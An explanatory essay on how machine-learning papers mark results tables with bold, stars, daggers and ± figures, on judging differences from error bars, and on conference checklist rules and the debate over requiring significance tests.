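Many readers look only at a paper's main results table, where a typical entry is "**91.50 ± 0.24***". The meaning of these marks varies between papers. Bold can mark the highest number or a lead that passed a significance test, the figure after ± can be any of at least six quantities, and a star's meaning depends on the caption, which may not explain it.

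### Bold for the highest number

In most tables, bold marks the highest mean in a column. Some number is always the highest, so a bold entry appears even when all the methods are equally good. Readers still tend to take it as a sign that one method is better.

In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 347 papers from a 2023 medical-imaging conference to measure how often authors rely on bold alone. Of these, 126 were on classifying images and 221 on segmentation (outlining organs or tumours). More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods and put the best value in bold. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested for significance. The median gap between the top two methods was 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

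They then estimated the probability that the second-ranked method was really as good as the first or better, for each of the 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers with enough published data. This probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and above 30% in 58% and 25% respectively.

For classification, the calculation uses the same two counts as McNemar's test: the number of images that only the first method got right and the number that only the second got right. Papers rarely publish these counts, so Christodoulou and colleagues derived them from the two accuracies, the size of the test set and an assumption that both methods were right on 67% of images. That figure was the median in their own experiments with five networks on 12 medical tasks. A Bayesian calculation with a flat prior then gives the probability. For segmentation,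 they used a paired t-test formula on the per-image scores. They assumed a correlation of 0.67 between methods and estimated standard deviations from the means where papers left them out.

The assumption that both methods are right on 67% of images can fail for accurate classifiers. If two methods score 90% and 89%, both must be right on at least 79% of images. The procedure then uses this minimum, which implies that the two methods never fail on the same image. With 500 images, the counts are 55 and 50, and the probability is 31%. Real methods usually fail on many of the same hard images. If both were right on 87% of images, the counts would be 15 and 10, and the probability would be 16%. The published estimates for accurate classifiers are therefore probably too high, though in this example even 16% is well above 5%.

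The estimates leave out run-to-run variation, so they are too low for claims about methods. With a flat prior, the probability is close to a one-sided p-value, so 86% is roughly the share of papers whose lead would fail a one-sided test at the 5% level, not the share whose claims are false. Christodoulou and colleagues calculate that a one-point lead in accuracy needs a test set at least eight times the median size, or about 4,000 images.

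### Stars and daggers

By convention, one star means p < 0.05, two mean p < 0.01 and three mean p < 0.001. More stars do not mean a larger difference. Motulsky (2014), in *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, gives two simulated experiments that both have a p-value of 0.001. The means are 100 and 102 in one, with 135 measurements per group, and 100 and 135 in the other, with three per group. Motulsky advises using stars only when a decision depends on that one test. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from a research network, recommends always reporting the p-values themselves.

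A paper that marks significance with stars should also state the unit of replication. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Deep Regression*, Lathuilière, Mesejo and colleagues (2018) trained each version of their image networks five times and marked the best versions with one to three stars from Wilcoxon signed-rank tests. Some versions have three stars, but five pairs of runs cannot give an exact two-sided p-value below 0.0625. The pairs were therefore probably test images, though the description of the test doesn't specify this. If they were images, the stars are evidence about those trained networks and much weaker evidence about the training choices that the study set out to compare.

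A table's error bars and significance markers can also be based on different units, such as seeds and users. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, prints the standard deviation over three seeds after each ±, but its daggers come from paired t-tests on scores for individual users. It averages over seeds before testing, which avoids counting each user three times, and it explains both marks. The daggers only support a claim about how these trained models would do with other users, though a reader who missed the explanation could easily assume that they also account for variation between seeds.

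Daggers have an even less fixed meaning than stars. Authors use them for significance, for single runs and for numbers copied from other papers. Shoeb and colleagues mark their primary setting with a dagger, and use a star for single-seed results in one table and for calibrated settings in another. Da Costa and Modenesi's benchmarking tool shows significance by colour. Each caption therefore has to define its own markers.

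Scores copied from other papers need a marker in the table because it is often unclear how they were produced. A copied score may be from one run, the mean of five or the best of ten, and it may come from different hardware or data processing. A significance test that treats the score as an exact value doesn't account for these differences.

### What the number after ± can be

Suppose a method scores 90.5, 90.7 and 90.9 in three runs on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Each entry below correctly reports these runs, except the last, which applies only to the 90.7 run.

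| What follows ± | Entry |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation over runs, dividing by *n* | 90.70 ± 0.16 |
| Standard deviation over runs, dividing by *n* − 1 | 90.70 ± 0.20 |
| Standard error of the mean over runs | 90.70 ± 0.12 |
| 1.96 standard errors | 90.70 ± 0.23 |
| Half-width of the 95% t-interval | 90.70 ± 0.50 |
| Standard error over test images, one run | 90.70 ± 0.29 |

The first two rows differ only in the formula. The population standard deviation divides by *n* and is right when the three runs are all the runs of interest, while the sample standard deviation, *s*, divides by *n* − 1 and estimates the spread of future runs. The sample value is 1.22 times the population value with three runs and 1.12 times with five. The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Error bars* point out that the Python library NumPy divides by *n* unless the user sets ddof=1, so authors can print the wrong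 value without noticing.

The standard error shrinks with more runs, but the standard deviation does not. Motulsky notes that with three values, "mean ± standard error" covers the true mean only 58% of the time, not the 68% many people assume. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 with three runs gives an 81% interval. A 95% interval requires a multiplier of 4.30.

Recent papers calculate error bars in different ways. Shoeb and colleagues report the sample standard deviation. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) plots 1.96 standard errors over 20 runs, and da Costa and Modenesi's tool prints the half-width of a 95% t-interval over ten seeds. For a method with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the error bars would typically be ±1.00, ±0.44 and ±0.72, respectively. According to da Costa and Modenesi, three other benchmark suites for graph networks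 report the standard deviation by default, so two papers in the same field can print different figures for equally noisy methods.

The last row of the table reflects only the choice of test images. Christodoulou and colleagues found that more than half of the medical-imaging papers gave no measure of uncertainty. Of the others, only five, all on segmentation, gave a standard deviation over an independent test set. The rest calculated it over cross-validation folds (rotating splits of the data) or training configurations, or did not make clear how they calculated it.

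Statisticians disagree about which error measure to report. Cumming, Fidler and Vaux, whose rules are listed in Harvard University's *On the use of Error bars*, prefer standard errors or confidence intervals to standard deviations. Motulsky recommends the standard deviation for showing variation and a confidence interval for showing precision, and thinks the standard error shows neither well. For a table with few runs, the sample standard deviation and the number of runs are the most useful to report, since readers can use them to calculate the standard error and a confidence interval.

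### Judging a difference from the error bars

Readers often check whether two error bars overlap. What this reveals depends on the kind of bar and the number of runs. Suppose two methods have *n* runs each and the same *s*. If their standard-deviation bars just touch, the means are 2*s* apart. The difference has a standard error of *s*√(2/*n*), so

*t* = 2*s* / (*s*√(2/*n*)) = √(2*n*).

With three runs per method, *t* is 2.45 and the two-sided p-value is 0.07. With five runs, *t* is 3.16 and the p-value is 0.013. The table gives the p-value when two error bars of each kind just touch.

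| Runs per method | Standard deviation | Standard error | 95% t-interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.17 | 0.005 |

A gap between standard-error bars is weak evidence of a difference, while 95% bars can overlap even when the difference is significant. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* describes informal polls in which scientists saw two methods with overlapping 95% bars of ±1.0 each, and a large majority wrongly called the methods statistically equivalent. The difference was significant because the methods were more than 1.41 apart. Independent errors combine as squares, so the 95% bar for the difference is ±1.41 rather than ±2.0.

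By a common rule of thumb, two means differ significantly if they are more than about three standard errors apart. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* limits this rule to means computed from at least ten measurements each. With five runs per method, the gap has to be at least 3.3 standard errors, and with three runs, at least 3.9.

Rules like this also assume similar run counts. GraphPad, a statistics-software company, gives two examples with samples of 10 and 100, where one sample has ten times the standard deviation of the other. In the first, the 95% intervals do not overlap, but the reported p-value is 0.35. In the second, the standard-error bars overlap, but the reported p-value is 0.005. These p-values match Student's t-test, which assumes equal spreads. Welch's test, which does not assume equal spreads, gives 0.005 and 0.37 respectively, in agreement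 with the bars. When both run counts and spreads differ, the choice of test can reverse the conclusion, and Welch's is safer.

None of these rules applies to paired runs. In an example from the Edinburgh notes, one model's loss is 0.1 lower than another's on all 1,000 test cases. The first model is clearly better, even if each model's standard error is 0.5 and the error bars overlap almost completely.

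Hashemi and colleagues count a difference as significant only if it exceeds twice the pooled standard deviation, *s*. When the two methods have equal spreads, this is the same as requiring that their standard-deviation bars don't overlap. The rule is reasonable for the three seeds they used, but its false-positive rate rises from about 7% to 13% if one of the methods doesn't vary at all. The threshold also stays at 2*s* regardless of the number of runs, whereas a t-test at the 5% level requires a gap of 2.27*s* with three runs, 1.46*s* with five and 0.94*s* with ten. A true gap of 1.5σ would usually fail the rule, and adding runs would make failure more likely.

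Their tables also show how bold type can conflict with a paper's own significance test. One table compares models that describe each droplet with two numbers or with five. The better value in every row is in bold, including a score of 0.878 against 0.868, although, according to the text, none of the task comparisons reached significance. The table also has a column that gives each gap as a multiple of the pooled standard deviation (0.4 for this pair), so readers can discount the bold.

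### A notation for mixed run counts

Many tables combine five runs of a small model, three of a larger one and a single run of the largest. Shoeb and colleagues handle this well in an appendix table of 11 settings. A column gives the number of runs, and the three single-seed settings have no ±. They mark the single-seed cells with a star, however, which many readers will take for significance. The following notation avoids that confusion:

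- **Run counts.** Each row has its number of runs, or each cell does if the number changes across columns.
- **Single runs.** A single-run score has no ± and no star. It has its own sign, such as §. A standard error over test items does not belong in a column where every other ± describes runs.
- **Copied scores.** These have another sign, such as ¶, and the original number of runs if the source gives it.
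- **Stars.** A star stands beside a difference, in a separate column, so that it is clear which two methods the test compared.
- **Bold.** The highest mean and every mean that the test cannot distinguish from it are all bold. Single runs and copied scores stay plain.

The column of differences should also give a confidence interval for each difference. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends reporting the effect size in natural units first, then its interval, and using the p-value only as support.

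*Bad Smells in Software Analytics Papers* (2018) criticises tables that do not group statistically indistinguishable results. It recommends the Scott-Knott procedure, which sorts the methods by mean and splits the list where the two parts differ most. If a test finds the two parts significantly different, the procedure splits each part again. Every method in the top group could then appear in bold. For a table of four or five methods, it is simpler to test every pair, correct for the number of pairs and look only at the comparisons that involve the method with the highest mean.

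When several methods share bold, some may be bold only because they have too few runs or scores too noisy to distinguish them from the best. With three runs per method, half the column may be bold. The caption should therefore define bold as "not distinguishable from the highest mean", which is a weaker claim than "equally good".

The caption also has to name the test, state whether it is one-sided or two-sided, identify the pairs (or state that the runs are unpaired) and name the correction for multiple comparisons. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reproduces a conference checklist that asks authors to state whether the ± is a standard deviation or a standard error, how they calculated it and which sources of variation it covers. The checklist also warns against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as an accuracy of 99.5 ± 0.8.

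An appendix should list the score of every run with its seed. Motulsky considers raw data the most informative display and thinks authors show it too rarely. The Greek reasoning model from the opening section averaged 73.8 ± 4.4, but none of its three runs came within two points of that mean, which readers can see immediately from a list of the scores.

Shoeb and colleagues list all 96 of their main runs. In their primary setting, their method and an older one both average 94.85% accuracy, but the new method was 0.31 points lower with the first seed, 0.50 higher with the second and 0.20 lower with the third. Because the two methods' scores moved in opposite directions from seed to seed, the 95% interval for the paired difference extends 1.09 points either way, about twice as far as an unpaired interval calculated from the published standard deviations. Readers could not have calculated the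 paired interval from the means and standard deviations alone.

### One table, before and after

Suppose a paper compares four methods with a baseline on CIFAR-10. The authors trained the baseline and method A five times each, method B three times, and method C once because it needs far more compute. They copied method D's score from its original paper.

| Method | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 90.70 ± 0.20 |
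| Method A | 91.50 ± 0.24* |
| Method B | 91.30 ± 0.16* |
| Method C | **91.70** |
| Method D† | 91.00 |

The caption reads "Results on CIFAR-10. Best result in bold. Stars mark p < 0.05." A reader would conclude that C performed best. Nothing tells the reader that C's score comes from a single run, that the run counts differ, or what the dagger means. The ± figures come from NumPy's default formula, so they understate the spread, most of all for B.

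The appendix that the authors ought to add would list these runs:

| Method | Scores |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 90.4, 90.6, 90.7, 90.8, 91.0 |
| Method A | 91.2, 91.3, 91.5, 91.6, 91.9 |
| Method B | 91.1, 91.3, 91.5 |
| Method C | 91.7 |

Three methods have several runs each, so there are three pairs to compare. Welch's test gives p-values of 0.001 for A against the baseline, 0.012 for B against the baseline and 0.28 for A against B. Holm's correction raises the first two to 0.003 and 0.024, so both gains over the baseline are still significant. A has the highest mean of the three, but its difference from B is not significant, so both are in bold.

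| Method | Runs | Accuracy, % | Gain over baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 90.70 ± 0.22 | |
| Method A | 5 | **91.50 ± 0.27** | 0.80* (0.43 to 1.17) |
| Method B | 3 | **91.30 ± 0.20** | 0.60* (0.20 to 1.00) |
| Method C | 1 | 91.70§ | 1.00 |
| Method D | not stated | 91.00¶ | 0.30 |

The new caption is longer:

> The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Runs differ in initial weights, data order and augmentation, and ± is the sample standard deviation over runs. Stars mark gains with p < 0.05 in two-sided Welch t-tests on unpaired runs, after Holm's correction for the three comparisons among methods with several runs. The intervals do not include this correction. Bold marks the highest mean among these methods and any mean not distinguishable from it. § marks a result from one run and ¶ marks a result copied from the original paper. Neither kind was tested.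 The appendix lists every run.

C still has the highest number in the column, but it isn't bold. The authors can discuss C's result in the text using a noise estimate from the other rows. The pooled standard deviation of the three repeated methods is 0.24 points, with 10 degrees of freedom. If C is equally noisy, the difference between its single run and a five-run mean has to be at least 0.59 points to be significant. C leads the baseline by 1.00 points, so the authors can report a probable improvement and state that they assumed equal noise. C leads A by only 0.20 points, and one of A's five runs scored 91.9, higher than C's only run.

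## Judging a paper: conference rules, a reader's checks and the case against required tests

Reviewers judge tables like these under their conference's rules. The most detailed rules come from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, which requires a completed checklist with every 2026 submission and rejects papers without reviewing them if the checklist is missing. Question 7 covers statistical significance. Authors should answer "yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments behind their main claims. They should also name the source of variation, such as initialisation or the train-test split, and explain how they calculated the error bars.

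Authors may instead answer "no" and give a justification. One of the two sample justifications is that error bars would be "too computationally expensive". A "no" is generally not grounds for rejection, but the review form in the NeurIPS handbook lists limited evaluation as an example of a reason for a borderline reject, so reviewers can still mark a paper down for weak evidence.

A "yes" on the NeurIPS checklist is weaker evidence than it seems, because the conference sets no minimum number of runs. A paper can qualify with three runs and a standard deviation, or with one run per method and a bootstrap over test items. Reimers and Gurevych found that such a bootstrap gave p < 0.05 in up to 34.5% of comparisons between identical methods.

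NeurIPS also prefers a "2-sigma" error bar to a stated 96% confidence interval unless authors have verified that the errors are normal. With three runs, the small sample is a bigger problem than non-normality. Even if the scores are normal, an interval of two standard errors either side of the mean covers the true mean only 82% of the time.

### How the rules have changed

NeurIPS introduced the checklist in 2021. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) wrote that they wanted to place minimal burden on authors and expected some to answer "no". According to the computer scientist Ben Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, the 2021 version had one line on statistics, about whether authors reported error bars, for example over random seeds. The 2023 version added "other information about the statistical significance", and the 2024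 version added the guidance on sources of variation, formulas and normality. The 2026 template keeps the 2024 guidance almost word for word.

ICML, another large conference, has moved towards fewer written requirements. Its 2022 *Paper Writing Best Practices* advised authors to give the number of runs, a justified measure of variation and the number of values they tried for each hyperparameter. The 2024 guidelines had only the one-line question about error bars. The 2026 author instructions mention no checklist, and the main review form asks more generally whether the experiments are well designed and support the claims.

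ICLR likewise asks reviewers whether a paper's claims have rigorous support, and its reproducibility statement is optional. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for language-processing conferences, bases its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, is stricter, as its reviewers' ratings for empirical gains are lower under the review form if baselines or statistical rigour are missing.

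It is unclear how often authors answer "no" to question 7, or whether reviewers act on the answer. NeurIPS publishes the checklists and reviews of accepted papers, so someone could check both. But rejected papers are public only if their authors choose, so the check would miss many papers that reviewers rejected for having too few runs. The NeurIPS program chairs, who already run randomised experiments on reviewing each year, could get better evidence by hiding the answers to question 7 from a random half of the reviewers.

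Statistical tests are still rare in at least one part of the field, AI evaluation. The post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any.

### Six checks for a reader

Readers can do most of the checking without training anything:

1. Count the runs behind each score. If the paper gives no number, assume one.
2. Identify the unit of replication. If the test compares test items, its p-value applies to the trained models and not to the methods.
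3. Compare each p-value with the smallest attainable one, which is 2/2ⁿ for a two-sided Wilcoxon test on *n* pairs. A lower value points to an approximation, a one-sided test or a different unit. If the minimum is above 0.05, "no significant difference" was the only possible result.
4. Compare the gap with known seed noise on the same benchmark. If σ is known, the gap has to exceed 2.77σ with one run per method, 1.6σ with three and 1.2σ with five.
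5. Count the comparisons, including those without a star, and multiply the smallest p-value by that number. If the product is above 0.05, no result survives a Bonferroni correction.
6. Look for selection, such as reporting the best of several runs, choosing a checkpoint by its test score or tuning one method more than another.

People often get the second check wrong because the test set is large. Even a very large test set gives no information about how a second training run would turn out, but a commenter quoted in *the easygoing relationship between computer scientists and null hypothesis significance testing* (2022) describes a widespread belief that enough data can replace statistical inference.

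Selection is the hardest problem to see in a results table. In *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, Schaeffer (2026) describes a labmate who spent three months trying to improve on min-p sampling, a method for generating text from language models. The min-p paper had the 18th-highest review score at ICLR 2025. The labmate found that almost any sampler could look best if nobody controlled for hyperparameter tuning. Extra seeds would not reveal this, because a better-tuned sampler can win with every seed.

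Question 8 of the NeurIPS checklist, on compute, can help readers spot possible selective reporting. It asks authors to disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example on failed attempts. If a project used fifty times as much, readers should ask how the authors chose what to report.

The next table applies the six checks to two papers from earlier sections. Zhang, Zhou and Wang adjusted the predictions of networks that plan routes, and Kumaresan studied a language model with a new router and an evolutionary process.

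| Check | Zhang, Zhou and Wang | Kumaresan |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Five paired seeds | Three paired seeds |
| Unit | Random sampling of solutions from fixed networks | Training runs |
| p-value and minimum | 0.031 in 16 cases, the one-sided minimum | 0.006 for the router (t-test); a sign-flip test could not go below 0.25 |
| Gap, in standard deviations of the paired differences | 1.1 to 11.7 in two of the cases at 0.031 | 7.4, 2.6 and 1.1 |
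| Comparisons | 22, uncorrected | Three; only the router passes Holm's correction |
| Selection | Only the six non-significant cases got more seeds | A second estimate of the evolutionary effect had p = 0.074 |

In Zhang and colleagues' paper, 16 cases have the same p-value, so readers need the fourth check to tell a clear gain from a marginal one.

An outside noise estimate helps with the fourth check of Kumaresan's paper. Log-perplexity is the same quantity as a language model's loss, and the 300-million-parameter model from the opening section had a standard deviation of 0.0082 in loss over five runs. If Kumaresan's model is equally noisy and shared seeds have no effect, the difference between two three-run means has a standard error of 0.0067. The router lowered the loss by 0.043, or 6.4 standard errors. The evolutionary process raised it by 0.028, or 4.2 standard errors, and the full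 system lowered it by 0.015, or 2.2 standard errors.

But the estimate of σ, 0.0082, comes from only five runs, and σ could be as high as 0.024. The three ratios would then be 2.2, 1.4 and 0.8, and only the router's gain would still be significant. The router result is the safest of the three by either method, although the two models and their training data differ.

### Open code instead of error bars

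Recht would scrap most of the NeurIPS requirements. He calls statistics "a bunch of arbitrary rules we use for approval" and complains that nobody has explained why, or whether, the checklist's statistical guidelines improve papers. He objects to making authors account for normal approximations and the like, but not to repeating runs. He describes the one-line question of 2021 as "not the worst question in the world" because some training methods are stable and others vary wildly.

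Recht (2025), in *metascience of pull requests*, proposes stronger norms about open code, data and models as the only mandate, so that readers can try a method and decide for themselves. Recht credits progress in machine learning to sharing data, rerunning code and competing on common tests. Current conference rules are weaker. The NeurIPS checklist guide accepts "no because the code is proprietary", and ICML considers whether code is available but doesn't require it. Recht blames the influence of companies, which write many of the papers.

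Open code lets others check a result, but a single rerun is as noisy as the original run. If a method with no true gain beat its baseline by luck and a reader trains both once more, the method will win again half the time. A method with a true gain of 1σ will lose the rerun about one time in four. If ten readers each train both methods once, their ten runs per method give a 56% chance of detecting a gain of 1σ, but only if someone collects the scores. Few readers have the compute to train the largest models even once.

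The NanoGPT speedrun combines open code with a significance test. The test would probably have caught some of the records that missed the target, but they were exempt from it. Without open code, their failure to meet the target might have gone unnoticed.

Recht also argues that systematic errors matter more than sampling errors. The min-p dispute supports this, and so does the Greek reasoning model's apparent loss on commonsense questions, which was caused by the answer format. Error bars over seeds would not have revealed either problem. But sampling error mattered in the Greek project too, since the researchers withdrew five conclusions because of the variation between three seeds.

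A commenter on Jessica Hullman's *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025) takes the argument further, claiming that precise figures for sampling error only confuse readers unless systematic error is much smaller. This doesn't follow, because error bars over runs still show part of the uncertainty, and systematic errors usually add to it. A gap too small to rule out seed noise is unproven whatever other errors the experiment has, and readers still have to check larger gaps for those errors.

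Recht argues that historically, optimisers, attention mechanisms and other major advances came from researchers' intuition and not from significance tests. But thousands of groups have since used those methods, which is far more replication than any conference could require. Most papers report much smaller gains. On the five tasks that Bouthillier and colleagues studied, the average published improvement was about 2σ, and two single runs of the same method differ by at least that much about 16% of the time.

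Recht also thinks the harm from p-hacking (trying analyses until one is significant) and from uncorrected multiple tests is "wildly overstated". *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025), a talk that responds to questions from Recht among others, treats p-hacking as a concern that statistics and machine learning share. The size of the problem depends on how many variants researchers try. If they try twenty that are no better than a well-measured baseline, the best one still beats it by the usual single-run threshold 40% of the time. Confirming the result with new runs removes most of that risk. Open code helps here too, if someone uses it to run the confirmation.

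The argument is stronger for very small test sets. Recht cites a mathematics benchmark with 15 questions and suggests simply reading the answers. If a model gets all 15 right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though an exact 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 78% to 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, start from the same weakness but conclude that valid error bars and significance tests are essential for evaluating language models. They argue that the usual formulas need replacing on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. Which side is right depends on the claim. Solving one very hard problem is enough to show that a model can solve it, so no test is necessary. But if one model solves three more of the 15 problems than another and misses none that the other solves, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.25, so the result doesn't establish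 which model is better.

### When a required test becomes a ritual

The statistician Andrew Gelman disagrees with Recht about statistics but also dislikes the checklist. In *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes*, Gelman (2025) expects new statistical ideas to help language-model research. He calls the checklist "a nightmare of bureaucratic red tape" and considers its focus on significance and error bars a bad idea. He values preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before the experiment, but would not make it compulsory.

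*Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* gives a general reason for such caution. It argues that no small, stable set of signals can separate good science from bad, and that useful habits cause problems when people treat them as universal requirements.

Question 7 is vulnerable to this problem. Authors can answer "yes" with the least compute by bootstrapping the test items from one run per method, which needs no extra training. Those who might have written "one run each" would then have a reason to add a significance star instead, and readers could take the star as evidence about the methods. A Wilcoxon test on three seeds also qualifies, although it can never give a significant result. Authors must also name the source of variation, which limits the damage if readers check it.

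Hullman shares the worry that statistics can give a false appearance of rigour, but argues in the discussion below the post that overgeneralisation is the larger problem. Authors compare a method with its rivals in a few settings and then imply that it should replace everything before it. Hullman asks how critics of the checklist would keep claims in line with evidence instead. Recht's answer is open code, but that doesn't stop authors from overstating what their own runs show.

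The commenter on Hullman's post also objects to testing the null hypothesis, because two different models never perform exactly the same. The premise is fair, but readers still don't know which model is better, and a significance test on few runs can mislead them about that. If the true gap is 0.2σ, σ is known and each method has three runs, about 6% of experiments will give a significant result, and about a quarter of those results will favour the worse method. A confidence interval is more useful than a star because it shows how large or small the gap could be, and nobody has to believe in exact equality to use it.

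### Who pays for the extra runs

The strongest argument for requiring repeated runs is that single runs often mislead. Reimers and Gurevych concluded that single scores are no basis for comparing methods, and the false-positive rates on the seven tasks they studied support that conclusion.

The usual objection is that such a rule would shut out work that needs a lot of compute, and the power calculations partly support this. Requiring at least three runs would triple the training compute, yet a t-test would still miss most true gains of 1σ. Ten runs would detect more of them, but few groups could train a large model ten times. A gap of six times a borrowed σ, however, is convincing from single runs even if the true σ is twice as large.

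For gaps of intermediate size, a good outside estimate of σ can replace some of the runs. If the true gap is 3σ and σ is well known, one run per method detects the gap 56% of the time. Three runs per method, with σ estimated from those runs, detect it a little under 80% of the time. Published collections of repeated runs, such as *PolyPythias*, are therefore most useful to groups that cannot repeat their own runs.

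NeurIPS already has a rule about wording, which takes no compute to follow. In question 1 of its checklist, authors state whether the main claims reflect the paper's contributions and scope. Under the guidance, claims should also match how far the results can generalise. Authors may answer "no" to question 7 without penalty, but NeurIPS warns that reviewers will not take a "no" to question 1 well. A paper with one run per method can satisfy both questions if it limits its claims to the trained models or shows that the gap far exceeds known noise. If it relies on a half-point gap to claim that the method improves accuracy, the honest answer to question 1 is "no", even if there is a good reason for answering "no" to question 7.

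Reviewers can apply this standard without asking for more training. The NeurIPS handbook reminds them that authors may lack the computing infrastructure for large new experiments at short notice, and encourages them to state what would change their score. They can ask for the number of runs, the score of each run, what varied between runs and how many variants the authors tried. For the opening CIFAR-10 case, a reviewer might write:

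> The 0.5-point gain comes from one run per method, and two runs of the same method can differ by this much. I would raise my score if the paper either reported more runs or described the result as a comparison of two trained networks.
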